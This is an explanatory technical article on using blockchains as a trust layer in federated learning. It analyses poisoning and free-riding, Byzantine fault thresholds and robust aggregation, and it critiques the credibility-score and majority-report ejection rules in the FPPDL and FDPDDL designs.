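# Blockchain as a trust layer for federated learning: removing malicious participants by consensus, and its limits

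## Training together without a trusted server

Federated learning lets several parties, such as phones, banks or hospitals, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each party uses its data to compute a change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and shares that change, which is called an update. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google, with mobile phones in mind. Organisations took up the idea later. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls the phone setting "cross-device", which may involve billions of devices, and the setting with organisations "cross-silo", which typically has between 2 and 100 members.

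In ordinary federated learning, a central server runs the training. Some designs move part or all of the server's job to a blockchain, a record the participants share, and let the participants decide whom to remove for misconduct. Whether this works depends on what such a record can establish and how many dishonest participants each part of the system can tolerate.

### One round with ten hospitals

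Suppose ten hospitals want a model that finds tumours on scans, and none of them may send its scans to another. In each round of training, a server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital briefly trains its copy on its own scans and sends back the update. The server averages the ten updates and adds the average to the model, and the next round starts from the result. All ten hospitals can take part in every round, but if the participants were phones, the server would first have to pick a sample of those that are free, because most phones are offline or in use.

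The average is a weighted one. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, a party that holds n_k of the n training examples gets the weight n_k/n:

new model = old model + the sum over all parties of (n_k/n) × update_k

A hospital with 4,000 scans therefore changes the model as much as four hospitals with 1,000 each, if their updates agree. The scans never reach the server, so it has to accept the reported count without checking it.

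Federated training can bring modest gains to most participants. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a test on 25 health centres, 24 of which got a better model from federated training than from training alone. The mean ROC–AUC rose from 0.845 to 0.872. ROC–AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

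### Why parties may not want the server

McMahan and colleagues conceded from the start that the parties still have to place some trust in the server. One worry is that training stops for everybody if the server fails or its owner takes it offline for maintenance, as Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*.

The server also sees the updates, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. For example, McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple language model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Larger networks make this harder but not impossible. A hospital that refuses to share scans may therefore not want to share updates computed from them either.

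A coordinator can also favour some participants over others. Balla and Lalis (2026) write in *AuditFL* that a compromised or biased coordinator can shut parties out, hide their updates, tamper with the averaging, or announce a result that nobody else can reconstruct. The server often belongs to one of the participants. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two centres trained a model for planning children's radiotherapy, and the server ran inside the network of one of them. Two banks competing for the same customers might not accept that arrangement, though two hospitals on good terms can.

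### Attackers, free-riders and honest oddities

Removing the server does nothing about the parties. A party can engage in poisoning, which means sending updates designed to damage the model or to plant hidden behaviour in it. Plain averaging offers no defence at all. Take one parameter, and suppose that nine hospitals of equal weight each send a change of +0.1. The tenth wants the average to come out at −1. It sends −10.9, and the sum of −10 divided by ten gives −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case: whenever the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum, a single attacker who knows the other updates can make the result anything it likes. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' word for a party that may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by colluding with others.)

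A value of −10.9 among nine values of 0.1 is easy to spot, but attackers can send more moderate values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that such values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm, even when few machines send them.

A free-rider takes the benefits of training without doing the work, though it doesn't mean to harm the model. One of the ten hospitals could skip the training, send back random noise, and receive the same model as the other nine, because ordinary federated learning gives every party the same model whatever it contributed. Suspicion of free-riding also does damage. Lyu and colleagues imagine banks that jointly build a model of small firms' creditworthiness. The large banks hold the most data, and they may withhold their best data for fear that smaller rivals will use the shared model to take their customers.

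Uneven data causes most of the difficulty, even though it involves no wrongdoing. Parties ordinarily hold different kinds of data, so their honest updates differ too. (Such data is called "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed".) *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya, 2025) describes a demonstration in which five devices learn to recognise handwritten digits, but each device holds examples of only two of the ten digits. Each honest update then pulls the model towards its own two digits. Similarly, if one of the hospitals treats only children, its honest update may lie as far from the other nine as a poisoned one would. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes telling malicious deviation from the legitimate behaviour of an unusual party as an open problem.

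### What a ledger adds

A ledger here means a blockchain, an append-only record that the parties share and extend by agreement. Many machines (nodes) keep a copy. Whoever adds an entry signs it with a private key, and each new block of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the previous block, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The blockchain gives the ten hospitals an agreed order of events, a signed history of who submitted what, and one shared list of current members, the credible set, instead of the separate lists they might otherwise keep. It can also record each hospital's balance of tokens, which hospitals earn by contributing and spend or deposit to take part.

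A smart contract is a program on the ledger that every node runs on the same inputs, so they all reach the same result. The hospitals could agree on a contract that automatically removes a member from the list once enough of the others have reported it, and no administrator could waive the removal.

Designers normally store the models and updates off the blockchain and record only their hashes on it, because the files can be too large. Rangwala and colleagues give the size of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, as about 100 megabytes, while public blockchains in practice accept transactions of hundreds of kilobytes. Balla and Lalis measured the difference in their own system, AuditFL. With 200 parties and 12 rounds, the models and updates took up 144.9 mebibytes, and the hashes took up 0.163 mebibytes.

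AuditFL also shows fairly exactly where the powers of a ledger end. The system keeps a coordinator but makes it act in the open. A party locks up a deposit, trains, stores its update off the ledger and publishes the hash. The coordinator fetches the updates, gives each a score, combines the eligible ones and publishes the hash of the new model together with the scores. A smart contract then divides the round's reward pool R among the updates that the coordinator included:

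payment to party j = R × s_j^γ / (the sum of s_u^γ over all included updates u)

Here s_j is the score of party j, and γ, a number between 1 and 2 that the coordinator fixes in advance, sets how strongly the payout favors the top scorers. With a pool of 100 tokens, γ = 1, and scores of 3 for one hospital and 1 for another, the contract pays out 75 and 25. If the coordinator swapped the scores to help a friend, the contract would pay 25 and 75, and every node would confirm that the arithmetic was correct. Balla and Lalis say explicitly that their ledger enforces the arithmetic of settlement but not the correctness of the scoring. Similarly, a party forfeits its deposit if its file is missing or has the wrong format, but gets the deposit back if it submits a poisoned update in the right format.

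The ledger proves that somebody recorded a certain score at a certain time, but not that the score was right. An outsider can check the scoring in AuditFL only if the coordinator has published the test data or committed to a procedure that others can repeat, and hospitals may have no scans they are free to publish. Running the test in the smart contract would be difficult, since every node would have to repeat the computation, and contracts have tight limits on computing and storage. Blanchard and colleagues identified the underlying problem in 2017, in work that did not involve blockchain. Machines that agree on which update to apply still cannot check that anyone computed it correctly on real data.

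A ledger may make privacy worse, because model updates can leak patient records and, as Avent and colleagues warn, data on platforms such as Ethereum is public by default. Encryption can help, but it adds complexity.

A permissioned network admits only approved members. Lyu and colleagues prefer this kind where membership is fairly stable, as it is among ten hospitals that know one another. In a permissionless network, which anyone may join, one actor can run many identities to gain many votes (a Sybil attack). Li and Dahmani (2023) proved in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* that a ledger whose validators join without putting up any scarce resource cannot guarantee both consistency and progress if the network can split.

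### Two thresholds

People cite two limits on the share of malicious participants such a system can tolerate, one third and one half. These are easy to confuse because they apply to different parts of the system.

The nodes that keep copies of the ledger must agree on its contents, even if some of them are faulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, models this as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. It proves that with oral (unsigned) messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. A network with f faulty nodes therefore needs at least 3f + 1 nodes in all. Signatures do not remove this limit on networks where messages can take arbitrarily long, such as the Internet. Castro and Liskov designed the protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* for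 such networks, and many permissioned ledgers adapt it.

If up to f of n nodes are faulty, the others cannot wait for more than n − f answers before they act, because the faulty nodes may stay silent. Any two groups of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f members, and up to f of those may be faulty and give each group a different answer. To guarantee that both groups share an honest node, n − 2f must be larger than f, so fewer than a third of the nodes can be faulty. For example, if 6 of 20 nodes are faulty, two groups of 14 share at least 8 nodes. At least 2 of these are honest, and an honest node will not confirm two contradictory entries. If a seventh node becomes faulty and the protocol still requires 14 answers, the seven faulty nodes can halt the ledger by staying silent. If it requires only 13, two groups may share only 6 nodes, all of them faulty, and the ledger can split into two versions.

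The second threshold concerns a vote on somebody's conduct. With 20 voters a majority is 11, so it takes 11 liars to convict an honest party. (Ten can shield a guilty one, because the remaining ten fall a vote short.)

| Members | Faulty nodes the ledger survives | Liars needed to convict an honest party |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 33 | 51 |

If seven, eight or nine of the 20 participants were malicious, the honest majority would still reach the right verdict, but the ledger that records it may already have stalled or split. A claim that a design withstands "up to half" malicious parties may therefore apply only to the vote.

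The comparison holds where the voters also run the ledger, but a federation can instead write to a public ledger that strangers maintain. AuditFL assumes such a ledger and that it stays secure while attackers control less than half of the deposited tokens, so its limit depends on the attackers' share of tokens rather than their number. The one-half figure also assumes that every honest voter judges correctly, which is doubtful when data are uneven.

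### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule for removing parties can miss an attacker, which leaves the model open to damage, or remove an honest party. Removing an honest party harms the other members as well as the party itself, because its data leave with it. If the ten hospitals expel the one that treats children, the model stops learning from children's scans, which no other member can supply. The party that looks most suspicious may well be the one whose data are most useful to the others. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) argues that the classical defences may exclude informative minority parties in this way when data are skewed.

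A stricter rule catches more attackers but also expels more honest members, and these wrongful expulsions accumulate over repeated rounds. Suppose a rule wrongly flags an honest hospital in 5 per cent of rounds, the rounds are independent, and one flag means permanent ejection. After 20 rounds, an honest hospital has a 36 per cent chance of still being a member (0.95 to the power of 20). Of nine honest hospitals, nearly six will have been ejected on average. Even at 1 per cent, the federation loses between one and two. Suspending hospitals for a fixed number of rounds instead reduces the harm, but in practice the rounds are not independent, because an unusual hospital is unusual every time and will keep getting flagged. These figures exclude false accusations that a malicious member might make on purpose.

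### Limiting influence instead

The parties can also keep every member and change how they average the updates. Robust aggregation combines the updates using a rule whose result a minority cannot change much. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the parties sent for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest; with ten hospitals and a share of 10 per cent, it discards one value at each end. In the earlier example, with nine changes of +0.1 and one of −10.9, both rules return +0.1.

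Blanchard and colleagues' Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers to guard against. It then selects the update with the smallest total. Its guarantee requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so ten hospitals can guard against three attackers, with each update measured against its five nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They also restate that every rule of this kind requires attackers to make up fewer than half of the participants.

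These methods need no accusation or vote, but they can still make the second error of shutting out an honest participant. Al-Masri (2026) observes in *FedTether* that honest parties with uneven data also send updates that are far from the rest, and that Krum discards a fixed number of updates even when nobody is attacking. In his tests, each of the standard rules failed against at least one of three attacks. A median can ignore the children's hospital's updates round after round while the hospital remains a listed member with no accusation to answer.

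The attacker also remains a participant, so it receives each new model and may try something different in the next round. A free-rider loses nothing when the rule ignores the noise it submits. To withhold the model from either one, the other participants need a record of how it has behaved.

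## FPPDL and FDPDDL: credibility scores and tokens on a ledger

Two early designs keep such a record on a ledger, as credibility scores and tokens. *Towards Fair and Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning with Blockchain* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them as DPPDL. Lyu and colleagues later renamed it FPPDL (Fair and Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning) and published it in a journal under that name in November 2020. *How to Democratise and Protect AI* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presented the other, FDPDDL (Fair and Differentially Private Decentralised Deep Learning). All five of its authors had worked on FPPDL.

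Both designs aim mainly at fairness, and catching cheats is more of a by-product. The papers criticize ordinary federated learning for giving a free-rider the same model as everyone else.

In FPPDL and FDPDDL, each party keeps its own model instead of sharing a single one, and improves it by buying parts of the other parties' updates. Its credibility scores for the other parties determine whom it buys from, and its tokens limit how much it can buy. The aim is "collaborative fairness", in which a party that contributes more ends up with a better model.

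### Scoring a party by its labels

Before joint training starts, each party uses its own data to train a model and a generator of synthetic samples. The generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Only the second network receives the real data, so the party adds noise to that network's training to obtain differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Both designs use ε = 4, a factor of about 55.

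In the basic experiment with handwritten digits, each party has 600 images, too few to train such a generator, so it first expands them to 60,000 by slightly rotating and shifting them. For tables of records, FDPDDL repeats each record 100 times. This probably weakens the privacy guarantee a good deal, because FDPDDL counts the copies as separate examples in its accounting, but the standard bound on ε is 100 times as large for a record that appears 100 times as for one that appears once.

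Party i then sends u_i synthetic samples, without labels, to all the others. They label the samples with their own models and return the labels. Party i adds its own labels, treats the most common label for each sample as the correct one, and gives party j the score

c_ij = m_j / u_i

where m_j is the number of samples on which j agreed with the majority. Suppose party i sends 60 images of digits to four others. Three of them agree with the majority on 54 images and score 0.9. The fourth is a free-rider that picks one of the ten digits at random, so it agrees on about six images and scores 0.1. Party i divides each score by their total of 2.8 so that they add up to one, which leaves about 0.32 for each of the three and 0.04 for the free-rider. (If most parties report that somebody's score is below an agreed threshold, that party loses its place in the credible set.)

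Nobody knows the true label of a synthetic image, so the score measures agreement, which is only loosely related to usefulness. In the first version of their paper, Lyu and colleagues wrote that two parties can help each other only if their data differ but overlap, and that parties with almost identical data should avoid buying from each other. Yet a party with almost the same data as i would label i's samples almost identically, and would probably get one of the highest scores. A party with an unusually good model loses points whenever it is right and the majority is wrong. Lyu and colleagues also concede that a free-rider in FDPDDL could label the samples by hand, but they expect this to cost too much in more complex tasks.

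### How the scores change during training

FPPDL repeats the labelling test in every round with the parties' current models, and updates the score as follows:

new credibility = 0.2 × previous credibility + 0.8 × this round's score

A party with a credibility of 0.30 that scores 0.10 in the next round drops to 0.14. After three rounds the initial score makes up less than 1 per cent of the current one, so a party can recover quickly from a bad round.

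The larger problem is that this test examines a party's labels, not the updates it sells. A party can label every sample honestly and still sell random numbers, or an update that plants a hidden behaviour in the buyer's model. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a remedy to future work. They add that such a party is unlikely to obtain a good model itself, which may discourage a free-rider but not a saboteur. They also say they designed FPPDL mainly for businesses that are legally liable for their actions.

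FDPDDL tests the updates themselves. Each party sets aside 20 per cent of its data for validation. It adds everyone's contributions to its model and measures the accuracy, acc. It then takes out party j's contribution and measures the accuracy again, acc_j. The score for the round is

x = acc / (acc + acc_j)

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−15 × (x − 0.5)))

and the new credibility is the average of f(x) and the previous credibility. A party whose contribution makes no difference has x = 0.5 and scores 0.5. If accuracy is 90 per cent with j's contribution and 85 per cent without it, j scores 0.55. If accuracy rises to 95 per cent without it, j scores 0.45.

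These scores are close together. A free-rider that sends values too small to matter gets 0.50, while a party that adds five percentage points of accuracy, a large gain, gets 0.55. With one such free-rider and three useful parties, the scores rescaled to add up to one would be about 0.23 and 0.26, so the free-rider would sell nearly as much as each of the others. Exposing it therefore depends mostly on the labelling test at the start.

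### Tokens

In both designs, a "gradient" means one entry of an update, that is, the change to a single parameter, and it costs one token. (FPPDL calls tokens "points".) Each party chooses a sharing level λ_i, which is the number of synthetic samples it releases divided by the number of its training examples. The same level later caps the share of its gradients that it will sell to any one buyer. The starting balance is

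p_i = λ_i × |w_i| × (n − 1)

where |w_i| is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of parties. With five parties, 100,000 parameters and a sharing level of 0.1, each party starts with 0.1 × 100,000 × 4 = 40,000 tokens. That is also the most it can earn in one round, by selling 10,000 gradients to each of the other four.

The starting balance rewards willingness to share but not the amount of data. A party with 100 examples that releases 10 samples starts with as many tokens as one with 10,000 examples that releases 1,000. As with federated averaging, nobody can check the number of examples a party reports.

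In each round, party i sets a budget d_i, which in FPPDL is normally its whole balance. From party j it buys

d_ij = min(c_ij × d_i, λ_j × |Δw_j|)

gradients, where |Δw_j| is the number of entries in j's update. In other words, the buyer divides its budget among the sellers according to their credibility, but no seller delivers more than its sharing level allows. The seller picks its largest gradients first. Here is one round for a buyer with 40,000 tokens:

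| Seller | Credibility | Gradients the buyer wants | Gradients it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 0.25 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.20 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| D | 0.15 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The buyer spends 34,000 tokens and keeps 6,000. FDPDDL adds a step that makes up such a shortfall with gradients from sellers with some to spare. In this example, C could supply another 2,000 and D another 4,000. Each of the four sellers would then have sold 10,000 gradients, and the credibility scores would have had no effect on the purchase.

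Trading moves tokens around but doesn't create any, so the five balances always add up to 200,000. Suppose there is no extra step and every party spends 34,000 tokens. A party with a credibility of 0.15 on all the other lists sells 6,000 gradients to each buyer, earns 24,000 tokens and finishes the round with 30,000. A party with 0.40 on all the other lists earns 40,000 and finishes with 46,000. Over many rounds, the low-ranked party can afford fewer and fewer gradients. The tokens hold weak contributors back more than they help strong ones, because the other four parties will never sell the high-ranked party more than 40,000 gradients in a round, however large its balance.

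### What the ledger records

FPPDL's ledger has two types of block. An initial block holds each party's starting balance, its synthetic samples and the public key that others use to check its signatures. The parties create a new initial block whenever somebody joins or brings in new data. Operation blocks record the trades. To buy, a party signs a download order, and the nodes check that the signature is valid and that the buyer has enough tokens. The seller places the encrypted gradients in public storage and signs an upload entry that contains their hash and a reference to the order. Once the upload entry is on the ledger, the tokens move to the seller automatically. FDPDDL works much the same way, and both designs can use either a permissioned or a permissionless ledger.

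Each party keeps its credibility list private, but the orders on the ledger probably reveal much of it. If a party with a budget of 40,000 tokens orders 8,000 gradients from j, anyone who reads the ledger can work out that the party's credibility score for j is 0.2, unless j's sharing level limited the order. The FDPDDL paper also proposes that smart contracts assign the credibility scores, which isn't quite consistent with keeping them private, because every node can see what a contract computes.

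A buyer might falsely claim that the seller never delivered, so FPPDL requires the buyer to put down a deposit with its complaint. The seller answers by revealing the unencrypted gradients, and the buyer loses the deposit if the complaint turns out to be false. Lyu and colleagues explain for FDPDDL that anyone can check whether the revealed gradients are the ones the seller delivered, because the ledger already holds the buyer's encryption key and the hash of the encrypted gradients. A seller that failed to deliver would also face a penalty.

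Under this procedure, an honest seller can clear itself only by showing everyone the gradients, so a buyer willing to lose its deposit could force the seller to reveal them. The check covers only delivery, so a seller that delivered random numbers, as promised and on time, would win the dispute.

### The trusted dealer in FPPDL

FPPDL lets a buyer see the sum of the gradients it has bought, but not what each seller sent. Each party j receives a secret key k_j, and all the keys add up to zero modulo a large number M. A seller adds its key to its gradients before sending them. When the buyer adds its own key to the sum of everything it has received, the keys cancel out.

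Suppose three parties use M = 100 and the keys 30, 25 and 45, which add up to 100, or zero modulo 100. Party 2 sends party 1 the value 7 as 7 + 25 = 32, and party 3 sends it the value 5 as 5 + 45 = 50. Party 1 adds 32, 50 and its own key of 30 to get 112, which is 12 modulo 100. That is the sum of 7 and 5, but party 1 can't tell which value came from whom.

Two further layers of encryption protect the files in public storage. The seller encrypts the masked gradients with a fresh key, and then encrypts that key with the buyer's public key. (Encrypting all the gradients with the public key would be much slower.)

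The paper suggests that either a trusted dealer or the parties themselves, using a multi-party protocol, generate keys that add up to zero. A dealer fits poorly with a design in which, as Lyu and colleagues put it, no participant trusts any third party. If the dealer colluded with a buyer, the two could subtract each seller's key and read its gradients. The parties also need new keys in every round and whenever the credible set loses a member. If party 3 left and the others kept their old keys, party 1 would compute 32 + 30 = 62 instead of 7.

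The scheme also requires parties to send a lot of data. A seller must replace the gradients it isn't selling with zeros, because all the encrypted lists must have the same length. With 50 parties and 100,000 parameters, each party would send 49 lists of 100,000 numbers in every round. The paper therefore recommends FPPDL for small groups of businesses, such as banks or hospitals.

Instead of using these keys, each party in FDPDDL limits the influence of any single training example on its gradients and adds noise to them before selling them. This has a privacy budget of ε = 2, on top of the ε = 4 for the synthetic samples. FDPDDL needs no dealer, and buyers can see each seller's gradients separately, which makes the leave-one-out test possible, but the noise reduces accuracy.

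### Fairness results

Both papers tested their designs on two sets of digit images, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), with 4, 15, 30 and 50 parties. In the basic set-up, each party had 600 images from MNIST or 1,000 from SVHN. Other experiments varied either the sharing levels, between 0.1 and 0.5, or the amount of data per party.

They measured fairness as the correlation between the parties' contributions and the accuracy of their final models. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, illustrate the measure with three parties whose contributions are 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 4 and 20 give a correlation of 1, while rewards of 2, 3 and 4 are in the right order but too similar, and give 0.91. The experiments estimated each party's contribution from the accuracy of the model it had trained alone, combined with its sharing level where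 the levels differed.

The ranges below cover two types of neural network and both variations:

| Parties | FPPDL, MNIST | FPPDL, SVHN | FDPDDL, MNIST | FDPDDL, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.85–0.98 |
| 15 | 0.76–0.90 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.79–0.90 |
| 30 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78–0.87 | 0.69–0.85 |
| 50 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.77 |

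The baseline was DSSGD, an older method in which parties exchange parts of their updates through a server. Its correlations never exceeded 0.4 and were often negative, because all the parties got similar models. The new designs clearly tie a party's final model to its starting strength, though the link is weaker with more parties.

This may not amount to fairness. If joint training raised every party's accuracy by three percentage points, the correlation between starting and final accuracy would be 1, even though every party gained the same amount. The measure also uses the accuracy a party could reach alone as a proxy for what it actually sent to the others.

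*CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), a later paper that shares an author with both designs, makes a sharper objection. It imagines two parties with accuracies of 60 and 80 per cent that end up with 70 and 70.1 per cent. The correlation is again 1, although the stronger party has lost almost ten points and would have been better off staying out. *CYCle* proposes aiming instead for a high average gain with a small spread. The example does badly on both, with an average gain of 0.05 points and a standard deviation of about 14. The paper notes that such losses are rare when the parties' data are alike and common when the data are very uneven. FPPDL and FDPDDL assigned images to the parties at random, so their data differed in amount but not in kind, and both papers leave uneven data to future work.

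If a small hospital receives a worse model because it had little data to offer, its patients suffer. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) review 121 papers and argue that many definitions of fairness confuse protecting the system with protecting the people it affects.

### Accuracy results

With 50 parties and a convolutional network, the type that usually does better on images, the test accuracies in per cent were as follows:

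| Method | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 94.05–95.45 | 81.60–82.31 |
| FDPDDL | 97.47–98.05 | 92.83–93.82 |
| FPPDL | 98.07–98.22 | 94.83–95.18 |
| All data on one server | 98.58 | 95.44 |
| DSSGD | 98.83 | 96.19 |

FPPDL came within about half a percentage point of training on the pooled data. FDPDDL did somewhat worse, as one would expect from its added noise, especially on the harder SVHN images. Neither the pooled training nor DSSGD had any privacy protection in these tests.

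However, these are the best accuracies that any party reached in any round. Because the system deliberately gives some parties worse models, the best result is a poor guide to the others' accuracy. The FPPDL paper plots the individual parties for groups of 4 and 15. In those plots, every party did better than it had alone, though progress was slower and less steady than with DSSGD.

For small groups, the gain from FDPDDL is doubtful. With four parties holding different amounts of MNIST data, FDPDDL's best accuracy was 94.39 per cent. The FDPDDL paper compares this with 93.81 per cent for training alone, but that figure comes from parties with equal amounts of data. The FPPDL paper gives 94.42 per cent for training alone with unequal amounts, which would leave FDPDDL with no gain.

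The FDPDDL paper also reports a test on records of diabetic patients from 130 American hospitals, in which the task was to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. With 50 parties, training alone reached 53.95 per cent, barely better than guessing, while FDPDDL reached about 74.6 per cent and training on pooled data reached 76.21. This is the most realistic of the paper's tests, and the gain is large, but the parties were not the real hospitals. In the basic set-up, each party had 400 records drawn at random, which removed the differences between hospitals that make joint training hard in practice. Unrealistic tests are common in the field. Taik and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on collaborative fairness and found only one with experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

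Lyu's next designs went back to a central server. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) kept the correlation as its measure of fairness. Xu and Lyu remark that the mutual scoring in FPPDL was designed mainly for a blockchain and may not carry over directly to a system with a server. In their own design, RFFL, the server scores each party by how closely the direction of its update matches that of the combined update. The server permanently removes any party whose reputation falls too low, whereas FPPDL and FDPDDL leave that decision to the parties.

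## The majority-report rule: how a party is ejected

FPPDL and FDPDDL eject a party when most of the others report it. Party i rescales the scores on its private credibility list to add up to one, and reports any party j whose share is below a threshold, c_th. If a majority reports j, the ledger drops j from the credible set. The remaining parties rescale their lists without j and compare the new shares with the threshold. They do this once after the opening labelling test and then in every round of training. Neither algorithm has a step for readmitting an ejected party.

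The FPPDL paper is not entirely clear about how many reports it takes to eject a party. Both of its algorithms use the word "majority", but its table of symbols has the phrase "agreed by 2/3 parties". A majority would be three reports with five parties and 11 with 20, while two thirds would be four and 14. The phrase may only mean that two thirds of the parties must agree on the value of c_th, which is the more natural reading of a similar sentence in the first version of the paper.

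### Who falls below the threshold

FPPDL's threshold is

c_th = (2/3) × 1/(|C| − 1)

where |C| is the number of parties in the credible set. Each party scores the |C| − 1 others, so 1/(|C| − 1) is the average share on its list, and everyone needs at least two thirds of the average. With five parties, the average is 1/4 and the threshold is 1/6.

Suppose party i sends out 100 synthetic images of digits, and three of the other four parties match the majority label on 90, 85 and 80 of them. If the fourth matches on m images, its share is m / (255 + m), which is below 1/6 whenever m is below 51. A free-rider that picks digits at random matches on about 10, so its share is about 0.04 and party i reports it. The other three honest parties will probably get similar results from their own images, which would bring the total to four reports, one more than is needed to eject the free-rider.

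The same arithmetic applies to an honest party with unusual data. A party that has seen only two of the ten digits will label every image as one of those two, and will match the most common label on about 20 images. Its share is 0.07, so the other four report it as well. If all five parties had unusual data, such as a different pair of digits each, the test would stop working, because every image would get five different labels and there would be no most common label to match.

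Requiring several reports protects honest parties from being ejected by chance. Suppose an honest party agrees with the majority 60 per cent of the time, and each of the other four parties tests it on 60 images with a cut-off of 51 per cent. Each will report it by chance about 7 per cent of the time, but at least three of the four will do so less than 0.2 per cent of the time, if their samples are independent. Requiring several reports doesn't help a party whose data are unusual, because all the others find the same mismatch.

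One test of FDPDDL shows this, though Lyu and colleagues present it as a success. They tested whether the parties could stop an attacker that uses training to generate images resembling other parties' private data. The attack works only if the parties hold different kinds of data, so the researchers gave the honest parties the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker 5 to 9. The honest parties rated the attacker very low and mostly excluded it after the labelling test, before any joint training. But a model trained on 5 to 9 cannot label a 3 correctly, whatever its owner intends. An honest party with the same data would have received the same score, and the others would have ejected it too.

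The labelling test is also weaker when there are few possible answers. In FDPDDL's test on hospital records, the parties predict whether a patient will be readmitted, so a free-rider that tosses a coin agrees with the majority about half the time. FDPDDL uses a slightly lower threshold, (2/3) × 1/n, which for five parties is 2/15, or 0.133. Even if the three other parties on the list matched the majority on all 100 records, the coin-tosser would have 50 of the 350 matches, or 0.143, and nobody would report it. With 50 parties, the others would have to match on more than 77 of 100 records on average before the coin-tosser fell below the threshold. That seems unlikely, because models trained alone predicted readmission barely better than chance.

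Lyu and colleagues write that when they simulated free-riders, the other participants excluded them at the start in most cases, and none got through both stages. They give no rates and don't say whether these simulations included the hospital records.

### The threshold experiment

Lyu and colleagues chose the factor of two thirds by trying out different values. For FPPDL they describe an experiment with four honest parties, which they also repeated with a malicious fifth party, apparently the free-rider that labels at random. These were the results:

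| Threshold as a multiple of the average share | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | The malicious party can stay, and fairness drops |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Fairness and accuracy stay relatively high |
| 1 | Training ends within five rounds |
| 2 (capped at a share of 1) | Training ends before the first joint round |

Because the threshold is the average, a party always reports at least one other unless all the scores on its list are equal. Suppose five honest parties match the majority on 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 of 100 images, whoever sends them. The party with 95 sees an average of 82.5 on its list, so it reports the parties with 80 and 75. The parties with 90 and 85 do the same. The two weakest parties also report each other, so each has four reports against it and both are ejected.

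The average among the remaining three is higher. The party with 95 now sees scores of 90 and 85, which average 87.5, and reports the party with 85. The party with 90 does the same, and two reports out of three are a majority. Each of the two parties left has only the other on its list, with a share of 1, which is exactly the threshold, so neither reports the other. The rule has ejected three honest parties, although even the weakest agreed with the majority three times out of four. With the factor of two thirds, none of the five would have reported anyone.

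The lower threshold makes such chain reactions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose there are six parties, and party i gives the others raw scores of 90, 90, 85, 52 and 10. The threshold is 2/15, or 0.133, so the party with 52 is safe with a share of 0.159. The parties then eject the free-rider with the score of 10. This raises the threshold to 1/6, or 0.167, but the share of the party with 52 rises only to 0.164. Party i now reports that party, although its raw score hasn't changed, because removing the free-rider raised the average.

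The experiment is probably a poor guide to the danger honest parties face in practice, because all four of them had images drawn at random from the same collection. They differed in how much data they had (between 150 and 980 images in one version) or how much they shared. A factor of two thirds suits parties like these but may be too strict for hospitals that treat different kinds of patients.

Later designs with a central server show the same pattern. In CFFL, introduced in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, the server removes parties that score below one third of the average share when the parties hold different amounts of data, and below one sixth when they hold different numbers of digit classes. CFFL's scores come from a different test, so these fractions are not directly comparable with FPPDL's two thirds, but within CFFL the best threshold was half as high when the parties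 differed in classes rather than in amount of data. Like FPPDL's, these values came from a search over several candidates. A real federation would have to choose its threshold without knowing which of its members are honest.

### Reports during training

During training, only FDPDDL tests the updates themselves. Its leave-one-out scores are so close together that a party has to do a lot of damage before its score falls below the threshold.

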